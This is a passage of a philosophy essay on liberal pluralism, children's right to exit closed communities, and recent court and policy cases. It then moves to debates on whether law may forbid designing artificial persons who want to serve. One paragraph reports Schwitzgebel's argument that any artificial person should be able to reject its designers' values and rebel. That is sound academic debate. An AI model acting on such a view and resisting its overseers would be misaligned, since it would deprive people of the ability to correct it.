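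*Liberal Pluralism* contains the better theory, and it makes Galston a moderate autonomy liberal about what schools must teach. He still requires less than most autonomy liberals because he wants members only to be able to leave. Once they have that ability, he has no reason to demand more reflection, and he can let parents teach their own faith as true. George Crowder, an Australian political theorist, goes further by combining a strong right of exit with autonomy-facilitating education for everyone. Jones objects that this narrows the range of values a pluralist state can accommodate. Galston's conditions narrow it too, since some communities may survive only if their children cannot judge any other life. But if diversity matters because it helps people find lives that suit them, such a community has a weak claim to protection.

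*The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* suggests a less demanding aim for schools, which is to give students a reasonable ability to leave when they feel that membership has become too painful, without trying to make them rational choosers of their beliefs. This would help a girl who is miserable in her church and needs to know where else she could go. It would do little for a contented woman who has learned to defer to others in everything, because she may never feel the pain meant to prompt her to leave. The anti-imprisonment criterion does not help her either, since it protects only people who wish to go. Galston would have to rely on his separate ban on servility to object to her upbringing. Both standards would have the same gap for a made mind that never wanted to leave its maker.

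## What courts and governments have decided, and the evidence on closed schooling, to 2026

The philosophers' dispute about exit concerns what a child will be able to do as an adult, but American judges have mostly considered how far a public school may interfere with the faith her parents are teaching her. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court gave parents more protection against such interference than it ever had outside the Amish case.

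### Storybooks in Maryland

In the 2022–2023 school year, Montgomery County, Maryland, added five storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl worries that her favourite uncle will have less time for her once he marries his boyfriend. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince marries the knight who helped him fight a dragon. Schools at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons. In March 2023 the school board stopped allowing this, saying that the growing number of requests disrupted classes. It also worried that pupils would feel stigmatised if they saw classmates leave the room whenever a teacher used one of the books.

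Parents of several faiths sued, and the Court ruled for them six to three. The board could keep the books, but while the lawsuit continued, it had to tell these parents when teachers would use the books and let their children leave those lessons.

Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion took its test from *Yoder*. A school burdens parents' religion if its teaching poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to instil. The school must then show that it is pursuing an interest of the highest order by narrowly tailored means, even if its rule applies to everyone and singles out no religion. The board could not show this, partly because it still let pupils miss other lessons, including sex education, which parents could refuse for any reason.

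The lower courts had treated *Yoder* as a decision about the Amish alone, because Chief Justice Burger had said that few other groups could make the same showing. Alito answered that Burger was discussing a claim to leave school altogether after a certain age, and that parents who object to particular lessons have less to prove. The distinction is fair, but Burger had also relied on the threat to the Amish community's survival, and the Maryland case involved no comparable threat.

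The justices disagreed about whether the lessons informed children or tried to persuade them. Alito called the books "unmistakably normative" and cited the board's guidance to teachers. If a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy, the guidance suggested telling the child that the comment was hurtful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, quoted another part of the guidance. If a child said that her religion forbids being gay, the teacher might reply that not everyone believes this, and that people can treat one another with respect without supporting each other's identities. The reply Alito cited comes close to telling a child that her parents are wrong, while the one Sotomayor quoted teaches the civil tolerance that the *Mozert* judges thought a state could require.

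Alito added that it would not matter much if the lessons were only "exposure", because exposure can undermine a belief too. He stressed the children's age, writing that a high school student may understand that a practice can be popular without being right, but a very young child probably will not. Ebels-Duggan had made nearly the same argument about a seven-year-old whose teacher presents several religions evenly.

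Alito also rejected the suggestion that unhappy parents could pay for a private school. Many private elementary schools in the county cost at least $10,000 a year. One Catholic couple, whose daughter has Down syndrome, expected to spend at least $25,000 a year replacing the services she had received at her public school. In *Mozert*, the judges had counted private and home schooling in the state's favour. Alito's answer is better for poor families, who may not have that alternative.

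Sotomayor thought the majority had misread *Yoder*. In her view, Wisconsin lost because it forced Amish parents to violate their religion by sending their teenagers away when they should have been joining the community. She pointed out that in 1988, in a case about a road through land that Native Americans used for rituals, the Court had rejected a reading of *Yoder* based on a law's "impact" on a religion. She also predicted that schools short of money would drop any book likely to provoke objections, so some parents would in effect decide what everyone's children read. Much like Gutmann and Macedo, she described public schools as places where children practise living in a multicultural society.

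The public limit in dispute was a required lesson, and the majority's reasoning most resembles Galston's. He thought the Tennessee schools should have excused the *Mozert* children, and he put the burden of proof on the state. But Galston would protect deep convictions of any kind, whereas Alito protected religious ones. Law professor L. Joe Dunman notes that the Court based the parents' right on the free exercise of religion, not on the general liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions*, 2026). A mother who objected to the same book on secular grounds would need another argument, because *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) had already held that philosophical objections like Thoreau's don't qualify for religious protection.

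The right also belongs to the parents. A ten-year-old who wanted to stay for the story would have no more say under *Mahmoud* than Barbara Miller had under *Yoder*. She would probably lose little autonomy, since she remains in school and hears from her classmates how other people live. She would lose more if her parents also withdrew her from history, biology and literature, and the Court set no clear limit on such withdrawals.

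### How far lower courts have taken it

In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) found a kindergartner's case "clearly controlled by *Mahmoud*". His father, a Christian in Lexington, had objected to lessons about sexual orientation and gender identity. The father identified ten books, and the judge ordered the schools to make reasonable efforts to keep the boy from their contents "in the classroom or any other school setting" (Religion Clause, *Lower Court Applies Supreme Court's Classroom Religious Opt-Out Decision*, 2025). The order goes further than excusing him from a lesson. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which opposes a broad reading of *Mahmoud*, said in July 2026 that the order is temporary, covers one family and does not require schools to warn every parent in advance.

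The U.S. Supreme Court soon applied the idea outside lessons. California restricted school staff from telling parents about a child's gender identity without the child's consent. Objecting parents won a permanent court order against these policies, but a stay kept it from taking effect. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with the parents and lifted the stay while the appeal continued. In an unsigned opinion quoted by Education Week (2026), the Court called the intrusion on their religious freedom greater than the one in *Mahmoud*. In August a federal court in Michigan revived a similar claim it had dismissed the year before, as Coleman (2026) reported in *Federal Court Revives Parents' First Amendment Challenge to Michigan School's Transgender Policy*. These cases are harder than the storybook case for anyone who shares Justice Douglas's concern for mature children, because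 a teenager who asks a teacher to keep a confidence has already said what she wants.

New York abolished its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after a measles outbreak, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. Amish parents challenged the law, but a federal appeals court upheld it. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside that judgment and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. According to the Harvard Law Review essay *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the justices had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without a religious exemption.

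The Second Circuit reached the same result again in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The Amish argued that vaccination burdened them more than any storybook, since a child can unlearn a lesson at home but cannot undo an injection. The judges replied that "a greater burden in degree is not necessarily the same burden in kind". *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* protect parents against a state that tries to shape what their children believe, and a vaccine does not do that. Another federal appeals court had said the same about West Virginia's law. Almost any liberal, whatever their view of autonomy, could accept this result on Mill's ground of preventing harm to others.

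### New York's yeshivas

The dispute over New York's Hasidic boys' schools, or yeshivas, is about private schools that give most of the day to religious study, whereas the storybook parents wanted their children to miss a few lessons at a public school. State law requires private schools to offer instruction "substantially equivalent" to that in public schools (Barclay and Schwartzott, 2025, *Substantial Equivalency Law for Nonpublic Schools Amended*). This requirement combines two limits, inspection and required subjects. In 2018 the legislature moved the final decision on certain schools from local districts to the state's education commissioner. In 2022 the state's Board of Regents adopted stricter standards and a procedure for enforcing them.

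Officials then began to find schools deficient. Shtetl's *Efforts to delay yeshiva oversight failed to make NY budget* describes a letter to one principal that listed missing subjects, including English, mathematics, science and social studies. It also says that officials told 16 schools to submit improvement plans. Six yeshivas refused to take part in the reviews. The state told their families that they needed to find a new school, according to the civil liberties group NYCLU.

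An association of yeshiva supporters had challenged the rules in a case that reached the state's highest court, according to New York Focus' *Bill to Loosen Education Standards Quietly Circulates in Albany* (2025). Before that court ruled, the legislature created new ways for a school to count as equivalent, as part of the May 2025 state budget. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, attributed the change to pressure from Orthodox Jewish leaders. Schools have until 2033 to comply, according to *Budget deal would delay private school education standards* (2025), and by then a boy who started kindergarten at five in 2025 will be thirteen.

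In December 2025, the New York State Education Department (NYSED) issued *Further Interim directions to Local School Authorities (LSA) and nonpublic schools*, which lets a school choose to be judged by its pupils' proficiency in approved tests or only by how many of them take them. While the law is being phased in, a school that chooses either route counts as equivalent at once. If officials had already ordered the school to improve, they must disregard that order for now.

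Mill also wanted the state to rely on examinations and leave the teaching to others, but he would have fined a father whose child failed. Under the participation route, a school could qualify even if most of its pupils failed, though the state would at least have some information about what they had learned.

In its *Statement regarding 2025 budget amendments to the Compulsory Education Law* (2025), the New York State Education Department said it was "profoundly disappointed" by the change. NY State of Politics' *N.Y. lawmakers defend nonpublic school rule changes in budget* (2025) quoted a department spokesman who called the change a "retreat from educational responsibility", and a legislator who voted for it and said the schools "do incredible work". The Jewish Press welcomed the change in *Yeshivas Get Reprieve From NYS Education Department Meddling* (2025).

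Galston's own theory provides a good justification for the 2022 rules, because a boy who cannot read English is unfit for almost any life outside his community. The result of the 2025 law resembles diversity liberalism, but a diversity liberal who takes exit seriously should be uneasy about it, though Kukathas could accept it more easily.

The conflict continues over government records and student aid. In November 2026 The Jewish Press announced that it had won an appeal for access to records on yeshiva oversight. The same month The Yeshiva World's *NYS Education Commissioner Betty Rosa Still Trying To Punish Yeshiva Students* attacked proposed regulations that, by its account, would bar many yeshiva graduates from state student aid. If that description is right, the proposal is badly aimed. It would withhold money from young adults who want to continue their education, including any who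 are trying to leave their communities, because of decisions their parents and schools made for them.

### England

English law requires parents to ensure that their child receives a suitable full-time education, "at school or otherwise". Families who teach at home need not follow the national curriculum. If a council thinks the education is unsuitable, it can order the parents to send the child to school and prosecute them if they refuse.

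A 1985 case about Talmud Torah Machzikei Hadass, an ultra-Orthodox boys' school in London, did much to define "suitable" education. Mr Justice Woolf held that an education may primarily prepare a child for life in his own community rather than in the country as a whole, as long as it does not foreclose his options to adopt another way of life later. The ruling is closer to Galston's right of exit than any of the American judgments are, and its condition about later options closely resembles Feinberg's view. It is hard to apply because Woolf did not say how much English or mathematics a child needs to keep those options open.

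Private schools face more demanding rules. They have to register, submit to inspection and actively promote what the government calls fundamental British values, including democracy and respect for people of other faiths. In 2017 inspectors failed Vishnitz Girls School, a small Orthodox Jewish school in London, partly because it would not teach pupils about sexual orientation. The inspectors expected a private religious school to provide the kind of lesson that American parents can now withdraw their children from in public schools. The English standard fits Macedo's argument that a free society has to form its own citizens.

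Running an unregistered school is a crime under the Education and Skills Act 2008. But a yeshiva that taught only religious texts could escape the rules because its curriculum was too narrow to meet the legal definition of a school. Officially, many pupils at these yeshivas were being educated at home. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which the government introduced in December 2024, proposed to regulate more full-time settings and make councils keep registers of children not in school. Ultra-Orthodox groups protested against it. A state cannot protect children it does not know about, and registration limits parents only mildly, so either Brighouse or Galston could support it.

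### Israel and Quebec

Israel has regulated ultra-Orthodox schools mostly through public funding, which depends partly on how much of the state's core curriculum they teach. A 2008 law exempted ultra-Orthodox secondary yeshivas for boys from the core subjects while paying them 60 per cent of the normal rate, and the High Court of Justice declined to strike it down in 2014. Funding cuts are the mildest limit on parents, but they work poorly if politicians can restore the money. Funding disputes still reach the courts. The Yeshiva World's *High Court Releases NIS 286 Million In Frozen Funding For Chareidi Education* describes a 2026 ruling that ended a months-long dispute over budget transfers, though that case was not about core subjects.

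Galston distinguished between tolerating a group and supporting it, and would presumably let Israel refuse to pay for a school that teaches no mathematics. The 2008 law supports such schools, which is more than his theory requires.

Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein, former members of the Tash Hasidic community near Montreal, sued Quebec, seeking a declaration that the province had violated their rights. They said they had grown up with almost no secular education and that officials had failed to enforce the province's schooling laws. In 2020 a judge refused to grant the declaration, giving weight to changes Quebec had since made, including closer supervision of home education.

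Their complaint is the one Feinberg expected from an adult whose rights somebody else had held in trust. It also shows that such rights are hard to enforce, because the adult's childhood is over by the time she can sue, and a government that has improved its rules can argue that a ruling would serve no purpose. A judgment for the pair could still have given other former pupils a basis for seeking help with adult education, which Ben-Porath would offer them.

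### What pupils learn

The New York Times reported in 2022 that a large Hasidic boys' school in Brooklyn, the Central United Talmudical Academy, gave state reading and mathematics tests to more than 1,000 pupils in 2019, and that all of them failed. This was one school, its pupils spoke Yiddish at home and many were poor, so we can't tell from this result how much the curriculum contributed. The tests also don't measure skill in analysing religious texts, which these boys practise for hours each day. But for a boy who may need to find work outside the community, the cause matters less than being unable to read English well.

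Hasidic girls usually receive more secular teaching than boys because religious study takes up less of their day. This complicates Okin's argument, which assumed that girls in traditional groups get less schooling. A Hasidic woman may be better prepared than her brother to earn a living outside the community but still find it harder to leave if she married young and has children.

The Amish evidence is more encouraging. In research published in 1971, John Hostetler and Gertrude Huntington found that Amish pupils did at least as well as pupils in rural public schools in arithmetic and spelling, but worse in vocabulary. The tests covered children still in elementary school, so they support White's view that eight grades gave Amish children useful skills, but they can't show what two more years would have added. They do show that a school closed to outside influence can still teach the basics,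 which makes New York's requirement look less like an attack on religious schooling as such.

### Who leaves, and what staying means

Hostetler's figures from the 1960s show losses of 30 per cent in one Amish church. Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt estimated in *The Amish* (2013) that about 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults, with large differences between communities. In Israel, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,601 adults, conducted in 2014 and 2015, found that more than nine in ten of those raised ultra-Orthodox still were. The Israeli figure relies on self-description, and it may miss members who have lost their faith but hide it.

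In a 2013 Pew survey of American Jews, 83 per cent of people under thirty who were raised Orthodox were still Orthodox, compared with 22 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Orthodox communities may have become better at keeping their young people, but some of the younger group may not have left yet. The figures also combine ultra-Orthodox Jews with modern Orthodox ones, who often attend university.

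We could not infer why people stay from even an accurate retention rate. Suppose that in each of two communities, 90 of every 100 young people remain. In the first, all 90 are content and could manage elsewhere. In the second, 50 are content, while the other 40 would leave if they spoke the country's language and had a trade. An argument for tolerance based on members' ability to leave holds only for the first community.

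Improving the schools and seeing whether more people left might not tell them apart, because schooling changes what people want as well as what they can do. If the share who stayed fell to 60 per cent, the community could say that teachers had alienated its children and, given Schinkel's warning, it might sometimes be right.

Helping adults leave would be a cleaner test, because it wouldn't change their upbringing. Suppose a fund offered language classes and a year's rent to anyone over eighteen who wanted to leave. If 30 of the 90 accepted, they had probably stayed because they lacked the means to go. If hardly anyone accepted, that would be evidence of contentment, though some might never have learned enough about other lives to want a different one.

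Evidence about how leavers fare has a similar weakness. Surveys often find them through support groups, which attract people who need help, and miss those who found work. Lawsuits such as Lowen's come from people with a grievance. Leavers may also differ from those who stayed, perhaps because they were more capable or had a relative outside who could give them a job. So even if most leavers did well, those who stayed might not have done well had they left. Where leavers did badly, the cause might be poor schooling or the loss of family and friends.

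## Whether the law may forbid making artificial persons who want to serve, 2006 to 2026

Offering money to anyone who wants to leave is a fair test of a closed community, but we would learn little from making the same offer to a person whose maker had chosen what they want. An artificial person designed to love serving people would turn the money down. Someone might have wronged it even if it were happier than everyone else in the household.

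Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, thinks the criminal law should mostly allow people to make artificial persons who want to serve, though he grants that making them may be immoral. The servants he describes have the moral status of human beings. They want to serve about as strongly as people want to eat and drink, can resist the desire only with great effort, and get enormous satisfaction from fulfilling it. They need not be attached to their maker, since a servant might be devoted to one owner, to people in general or only to doing laundry, but most of the arguments also apply to built-in loyalty.

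### Petersen's defence and its critics

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends making contented servants, a position he first took in 2007. He imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes people to order. One button produces an ordinary person, and others produce people who crave mathematics, enjoy nothing more than making others happy, or love washing and folding clothes. He argues that it is surprisingly hard to say which button would be wrong to press.

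1. Natural selection might, over a very long time, produce human beings who love helping others above all else.
2. It would not be wrong to give birth to one of them.
3. The machine could make a molecular duplicate of such a person.
4. Two people who are exactly alike are equally free, however they came to exist.
5. So it would not be wrong to make the duplicate.

Petersen extends this to the person who loves laundry, because he thinks that what someone wants makes no difference to how freely they pursue it. He adds that making this person wrongs nobody. If the machine had made a sculptor instead, it would have made someone else, so the launderer cannot complain of missing a sculptor's life. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Petersen does think it would be wrong to design people who would be miserable, or to keep a servant at work after it had reasoned its way out of wanting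 to serve. He also thinks that if people stopped wearing clothes, we would have to give the launderers something to wash. He admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy here".

His critics disagree about what is wrong with making willing servants. In 2006 Mark Walker had already objected to a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after one family's children, because its maker denies it the chance to choose its own plan of life. According to Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Maciej Musiał argued in 2017 that designing servants creates an unequal relationship in which they cannot form an independent identity. Chomanski argued in 2019 that the makers show the vice of manipulativeness. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, object that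 such servants would lack self-respect and would have had no chance to explore other values. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that making them impairs their autonomy. Schwitzgebel's own objection goes furthest, because he thinks any artificial person must be able to reject its designers' values and rebel.

### Bales on autonomy

Bales designs his example to exclude the usual objections to servitude. His servants are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and may leave whenever they like. They have wanted to serve for as long as they have existed, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. All their desires are also connected with serving.

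He uses "autonomy" to mean governing oneself, which is broader than the capacity to examine one's values. He makes two assumptions about it that some philosophers reject. One is that a person's autonomy depends partly on their relations with others, as Raz thought when he made independence from manipulation a condition of it. The other is that autonomy depends on a person's past. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann works very hard and Beth, who is in the same department, does not. The dean then hypnotises Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Although the two women now want the same things, only Ann seems autonomous.

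Anyone who agrees has reason to doubt that people who are exactly alike are equally free. Petersen could answer that the dean overrode desires Beth already had, whereas a newly made servant has none to override. So Bales needs to explain why choosing someone's first desires can also be wrong.

1. People govern themselves only if they respect themselves enough to treat their own lives as mattering, whatever others happen to want.
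2. A willing servant wants to vacuum only because someone wants a clean room, and to drive only because someone wants to be elsewhere. All its desires derive from other people's.
3. A person who lives like this is not responding properly to their own value, however much they enjoy it.
4. A maker who points someone's whole will at other people's wishes treats that person as a tool, and nobody may shape another's desires in a way that disrespects them.
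5. So a willing servant's autonomy suffers both from what it wants and from how it came to want it.
6. Autonomy is a central part of a good life, so there is a strong reason not to make willing servants, though other reasons might outweigh it.

Bales supports the third step with Thomas Hill's example of the wife who puts her husband's wishes before her own. The servant has even less independence, since the wife still has some desires of her own. In the fourth step, Bales explains why most of the causes that shape us are harmless. The laws of physics cannot disrespect anyone, and parents can influence a child's desires without making the child a tool.

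He also considers an account, based on Mele's work, on which a maker compels a person by giving them desires they cannot shed. People cannot shed hunger either, but they have many other desires, most of which can change. On this account, a maker could give an artificial person a lasting wish to help people as long as it also had plenty of desires that it could revise or had formed for itself. A loyal mind might therefore be autonomous if it had friends, hobbies and opinions of its own, but not if it had only its loyalty.

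Petersen had mentioned Labrador retrievers, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Bales answers that Labradors have many desires unrelated to ours, and often want to keep fetching after their owners have had enough. The nonidentity problem is harder for Bales, because a servant that would otherwise not exist seems no worse off for existing. He replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away may do her no harm on balance, but he has still overruled her. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life, and Bales explains this by saying that they created someone who would lack autonomy.

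The restaurant case shows that harm is not the only way to wrong someone. Kavka's case is less useful, since the child will presumably face force and ownership, which Bales removed from his own example. The argument also covers fewer servants than it might seem. Petersen's launderer wants clean clothes for their own sake and would still want them if every human disappeared, so her desires are not derivative. Bales thinks it is enough that her maker gave her the desire because it was useful to the maker. But parents sometimes encourage a daughter to love farming because they need help with the harvest, and we don't usually think this alone makes her less autonomous. Bales has a stronger case against loyalty to an owner, because a loyal servant takes the owner's wishes as its guide.

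### Self-respect and time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Garza consider servants who would give up much more than their labour. Robo-Jeeves, a butler, would burn off his legs to make his owner smile, and endorses whatever political views his owner holds. Another example, from a Douglas Adams novel, is a talking cow that invites diners to feel its rump before it is slaughtered for their steaks. The cow consents, and will be horribly disappointed if the diners refuse. But it has the mind of a person and thinks its life matters less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the cow's designers, and propose that any AI with human moral status should have "an appropriate appreciation of its own value".

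They find a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe harder to judge, because it serves science rather than a master. As soon as it wakes, it begins a three-day plunge into the Sun to collect data, and it dies in ecstasy. They compare it with Second Probe, which makes the same dive for the same reasons but grew up with robot parents, went to school, met others with different values and chose solar science as a career. They think the choice is more fully Second Probe's own. So they would also require makers to give an artificial person time to explore other values and perhaps change its own.

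Callan and Brighouse ask for something similar for children. But an artificial person would judge the alternatives by the values it started with, so its maker would also have to leave those values weak enough to change.

Schwitzgebel applies the demand for self-respect to AI safety. Developers want systems that share human goals and will not act against human interests. He argues that nobody can guarantee this of a self-respecting person, who would resist sufficiently bad treatment. He thinks people who want safe AI should build systems that are not persons, unless only a safe artificial person could save humanity. A rule that every artificial person must be able to rebel would protect those persons at some risk to the public, so legislators who accepted his argument might find it easier to ban making artificial persons altogether.

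### The professor and his student

Chomanski begins his case against prohibition with a short argument based on Mill's harm principle.

1. The only purpose of criminal law is to prevent harm to other people.
2. Bringing willing servants into existence harms neither them nor anyone else.
3. So the criminal law should not forbid it.

He finds the second premise plausible because of the nonidentity problem, but he spends most of the article arguing that the conclusion holds even if one or both premises are false. In his cases, a private person responds to wrongdoing with force, and the response seems outrageous. Criminal punishment also uses force, so he infers that it would be excessive too.

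Suppose makers do harm their servants by dictating their lives to them. Chomanski compares such makers to a philosophy professor who wants a gifted student to develop his theories. The professor recommends graduate school. He doesn't mention the philosophy majors he knows who flourished in law, business and journalism, but does mention some who didn't. The student trusts him completely and comes away with an overwhelming desire for an academic career. If someone then kidnapped the professor and locked him in a utility closet, we would think the kidnapper had gone much too far.

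We might judge the professor differently if he had slipped a mind-control pill into the student's water, but Chomanski denies that designing a servant resembles this. The pill overrides abilities and values the student already has, and a mind that does not exist yet has none. He thinks a closer comparison is a first-year student who has no idea what career she wants. Over time the professor gives her a love of philosophy and a willingness to spend long hours on difficult texts, and then steers her as before. Something would have shaped her goals anyway, and kidnapping him would still be excessive. In another version, the professor sends a brilliant student to mediocre graduate programmes, where the student achieves less than he could have but is happy. Nobody would jail the professor for that either, which answers the complaint that servants never reach their potential.

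The pill may be more relevant than Chomanski allows. Bales points out that systems made by machine learning might undergo brainwashing if training changes desires they already have. Suppose a company trains an artificial person in stages, finds halfway through that it wants to paint, and trains that desire out of it. The company has done much the same thing as the professor with his pill. Chomanski's comparison with the first-year student works only if the maker gives the mind the intended desires from the start, or if there is no one to wrong until training ends.

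### The farm, the commune and the convent

Legal moralists think the state may punish some serious wrongs even if they harm no one. One of them, Antony Duff, thinks implicitly denying another person's moral status can be such a wrong. Chomanski replies with an example. Old McDonald and his wife Wendy have a son, Ronald, only so that he will work on their farm and inherit it. They raise him to be obedient, though they would grudgingly let him leave for another career. A neighbour named Denny decides that they have denied Ronald's moral status. She kidnaps him and threatens to shoot his parents if they interfere, or in another version locks the parents in her barn for a year. Even if she is right that they wronged Ronald, she has overreacted. Chomanski thinks we should say the same if the McDonalds had given Ronald genes for obedience and enjoying farm work.

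Another moralist, Steven Wall, thinks the law may promote good character. Chomanski answers that artificial servants could be kind, honest and hard-working, and that helping people is not a worthless way to live. He accepts that their makers might have worse characters, but says the same is true of a miserable schoolteacher whose example puts bright children off college, and that it would be wrong to jail her.

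Chomanski uses two more cases to answer a moralist who might reply that servility is itself a vice. A secluded commune teaches its members from a very young age to do nothing to protect their own property. In a convent, nuns take in abandoned newborns and raise them to put other people's needs absolutely first. The children are free to leave when they grow up, but they will very probably stay servile for a long time, perhaps for life. A woman named Rand breaks into both places, locks the leaders in cages and gives the children to families whose values she approves of. Chomanski thinks she has almost no justification, even if the surrounding community told her to do it. He would rather withdraw any public funds, let neighbours refuse to deal with the nuns, and let critics write books against them.

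Most of the limits that states place on parents, such as inspection, required subjects and compulsory attendance, fall somewhere between cages and critical books. Callan's idea of ethical servility fits the convent closely. He would deny the nuns a veto over schooling that helps the children understand other ways of life, but he would not cage the nuns. A person can agree with Chomanski about Rand and still think that the children should go to such a school.

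### Extreme servility

Chomanski makes a possible exception for servants like the cow and Robo-Jeeves. He thinks intuitions will differ about whether the state should step in, and he worries mainly about where to draw the line. If lawmakers forbid a butler who would die to spare his owner a 1 per cent loss of welfare, they must also decide about losses of 10 per cent and 50 per cent, and about a servant who would die for a 15 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. Courts would also struggle to establish when a particular servant was programmed to sacrifice itself. So he suggests a deliberately vague law against engineering servants with "grossly inadequate" self-respect. Communities could then set their own thresholds, perhaps through their judges.

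Partly arbitrary lines are common in law. A driver is barely more dangerous at one mile an hour over the speed limit than at the limit, but we still want a limit. A vague criminal law has its own drawback, since makers would not know in advance what they may build.

Local thresholds also suit upbringing better than manufacture. Parents who dislike their town's rules have to move, whereas a company can build its servants wherever the rules are loosest and sell them everywhere else. Stricter communities could refuse to admit these servants, but they would be turning away persons who had done nothing wrong. Even an imperfect minimum standard, shared by all makers, would spare communities that choice.

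### A mind with no earlier character

Chomanski admits that the state would have a much stronger case if the McDonalds were violating Ronald's right to an open future. But he doubts that the right exists and points out that states do not enforce every right by punishment. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children freedom of expression, but nobody expects the police to arrest a parent who tells a child to shut up and do some homework.

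Chomanski also doubts that Feinberg's right covers every artificial person. Feinberg's answer to the puzzle of self-determination relied on the rudimentary character each baby already has. Chomanski argues that a designed mind may have no character before its maker's decisions, and if so, Feinberg's answer fails for that mind.

This is a fair criticism of Feinberg's argument, but it would be strange if makers could escape a duty by controlling more. Parents who could choose every trait of a baby would not owe the future adult less than other parents do. Makers also partly decide whether a person has a native character. Petersen's machine has buttons that leave much of the design to chance, and a person made that way would have a temperament nobody chose. If an open future requires some native character, one might conclude that makers should provide for it. The weak interpretation of the right,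 as a claim to become someone able to choose, does not depend on native character, because it concerns what the person can eventually do, whoever chose their first traits.

Chomanski also argues that installing values in an instant is not worse than teaching them over a childhood merely because it is faster. The argument adapts one that the philosopher David Chalmers made about gradually replacing a brain with synthetic parts. Suppose a person's values form at 1 per cent of the total each month, and we judge whoever instilled them. It would be odd to change that judgement if each 1 per cent took twenty days, or a week, or a day. Chomanski concludes that if no small increase in speed matters, the change from gradual to instant does not matter either.

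But small differences in speed can add up. At 1 per cent a month, a girl would get her full set of values in 100 months, or a little over eight years. After five years she would have 60 per cent of them, which she could use to question the next ones, and she would have had time to hear what her friends thought. At 1 per cent a second, the process would take less than two minutes, and she could do neither. Yet no single small increase in speed between these two rates would take this chance away.

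Chomanski replies to a similar point from Schwitzgebel and Garza that the people in his own cases need not have reflected on their values, and that a servant could examine its values later. But the servant could judge them only by standards its maker had installed. He is right that speed alone makes no moral difference. A girl who spent the eight years shut in a room with her maker would have little more to judge her values by than if her maker had formed them in two minutes.

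### Kidnappers and regulators

Clancy, Denny and Rand act without warning or trial, and their victims cannot appeal. Much of what is shocking about their conduct disappears when a legislature publishes a rule and gives people time to comply. If Clancy locked a restaurant owner in a closet for having no fire exit, we would be appalled, but we would still want fire regulations. Chomanski says in a note that Clancy's conduct would seem just as violent if he were a police chief enforcing the law. But we may be reacting to the closet, which is not part of an ordinary legal penalty.

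Chomanski also considers a milder measure, in which Clancy forbids the professor to advise students and kidnaps him only if he carries on. Chomanski thinks this is hardly better, because a threat of violence backs up the ban. That argument would count against nearly all regulation. A surgeon who loses her licence and keeps operating may eventually go to jail, but few people conclude that states should stop licensing surgeons. There is also a special reason to leave the professor alone, because punishing bad advice would make people afraid to give any. Rules about how companies design minds would not have that effect.

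The genetic version of the farm case is the closest to designing a servant, but it supports less than Chomanski thinks. Denny's kidnapping is wrong largely because Ronald already exists and would lose his home. A law that stopped clinics from selling a gene for obedience would not take a child from anyone. Our reaction to Denny is therefore good evidence against removing Ronald, which is among the most severe public limits, but little evidence about a rule that applies before anyone exists, as a limit on built-in loyalty would have to.

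Even if all of Chomanski's verdicts are correct, the state could still license makers, inspect their designs, set design requirements and refuse to enforce contracts that treat a person as property. A company that broke the rules would usually face a fine or the loss of its licence. Refusing to enforce a contract involves no threat of violence, so his objection to coercion does not apply to it.

### Nuns, parents and companies

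Nobody designed the temperaments of the children in the convent. A stubborn girl may resist the nuns' lessons from the age of four, and she will probably meet a doctor and other visitors. Chomanski stipulates that the nuns are very effective, but it is hard to set aside what we know about children, and the case may seem tolerable partly because we expect some of them to turn out differently. If the nuns could guarantee before birth that every child would put others first for life, many people who would leave the original convent alone would probably want the state to stop this.

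Parents also have claims that a company lacks. Brighouse and Swift defend parents' freedom for the sake of the intimate relationship between parent and child, and Clayton does not want officials watching families at home. Neither reason protects a firm that designs a servant, delivers it to a customer and never sees it again. Bales adds that having children gives meaning to many people's lives, which supports a broad right to have them. He thinks there is plausibly no such right to create AIs. A woman who made one artificial person and brought it up at home would be more like a parent, and the state would have more reason to leave her alone.

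A company can also repeat its mistakes on a larger scale than a family can. The McDonalds shape one boy, whose sister might grow up differently and tell him about another life. A company could sell a million servants with the same design, and if that design left them unable to question their service, none of them could help the others.

Licensing would not remove Chomanski's worry about finding out what a servant was programmed to do. Testing a finished mind would mean examining someone the maker might already have wronged. To avoid that, inspectors would have to judge the design beforehand, from plans or from simpler systems that were clearly not persons, and these might not show how the finished mind would behave. If inspectors could not predict that well enough, the state would have to either refuse a licence or accept the risk on behalf of someone who did not yet exist.

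## What each liberal view implies for makers who build in loyalty

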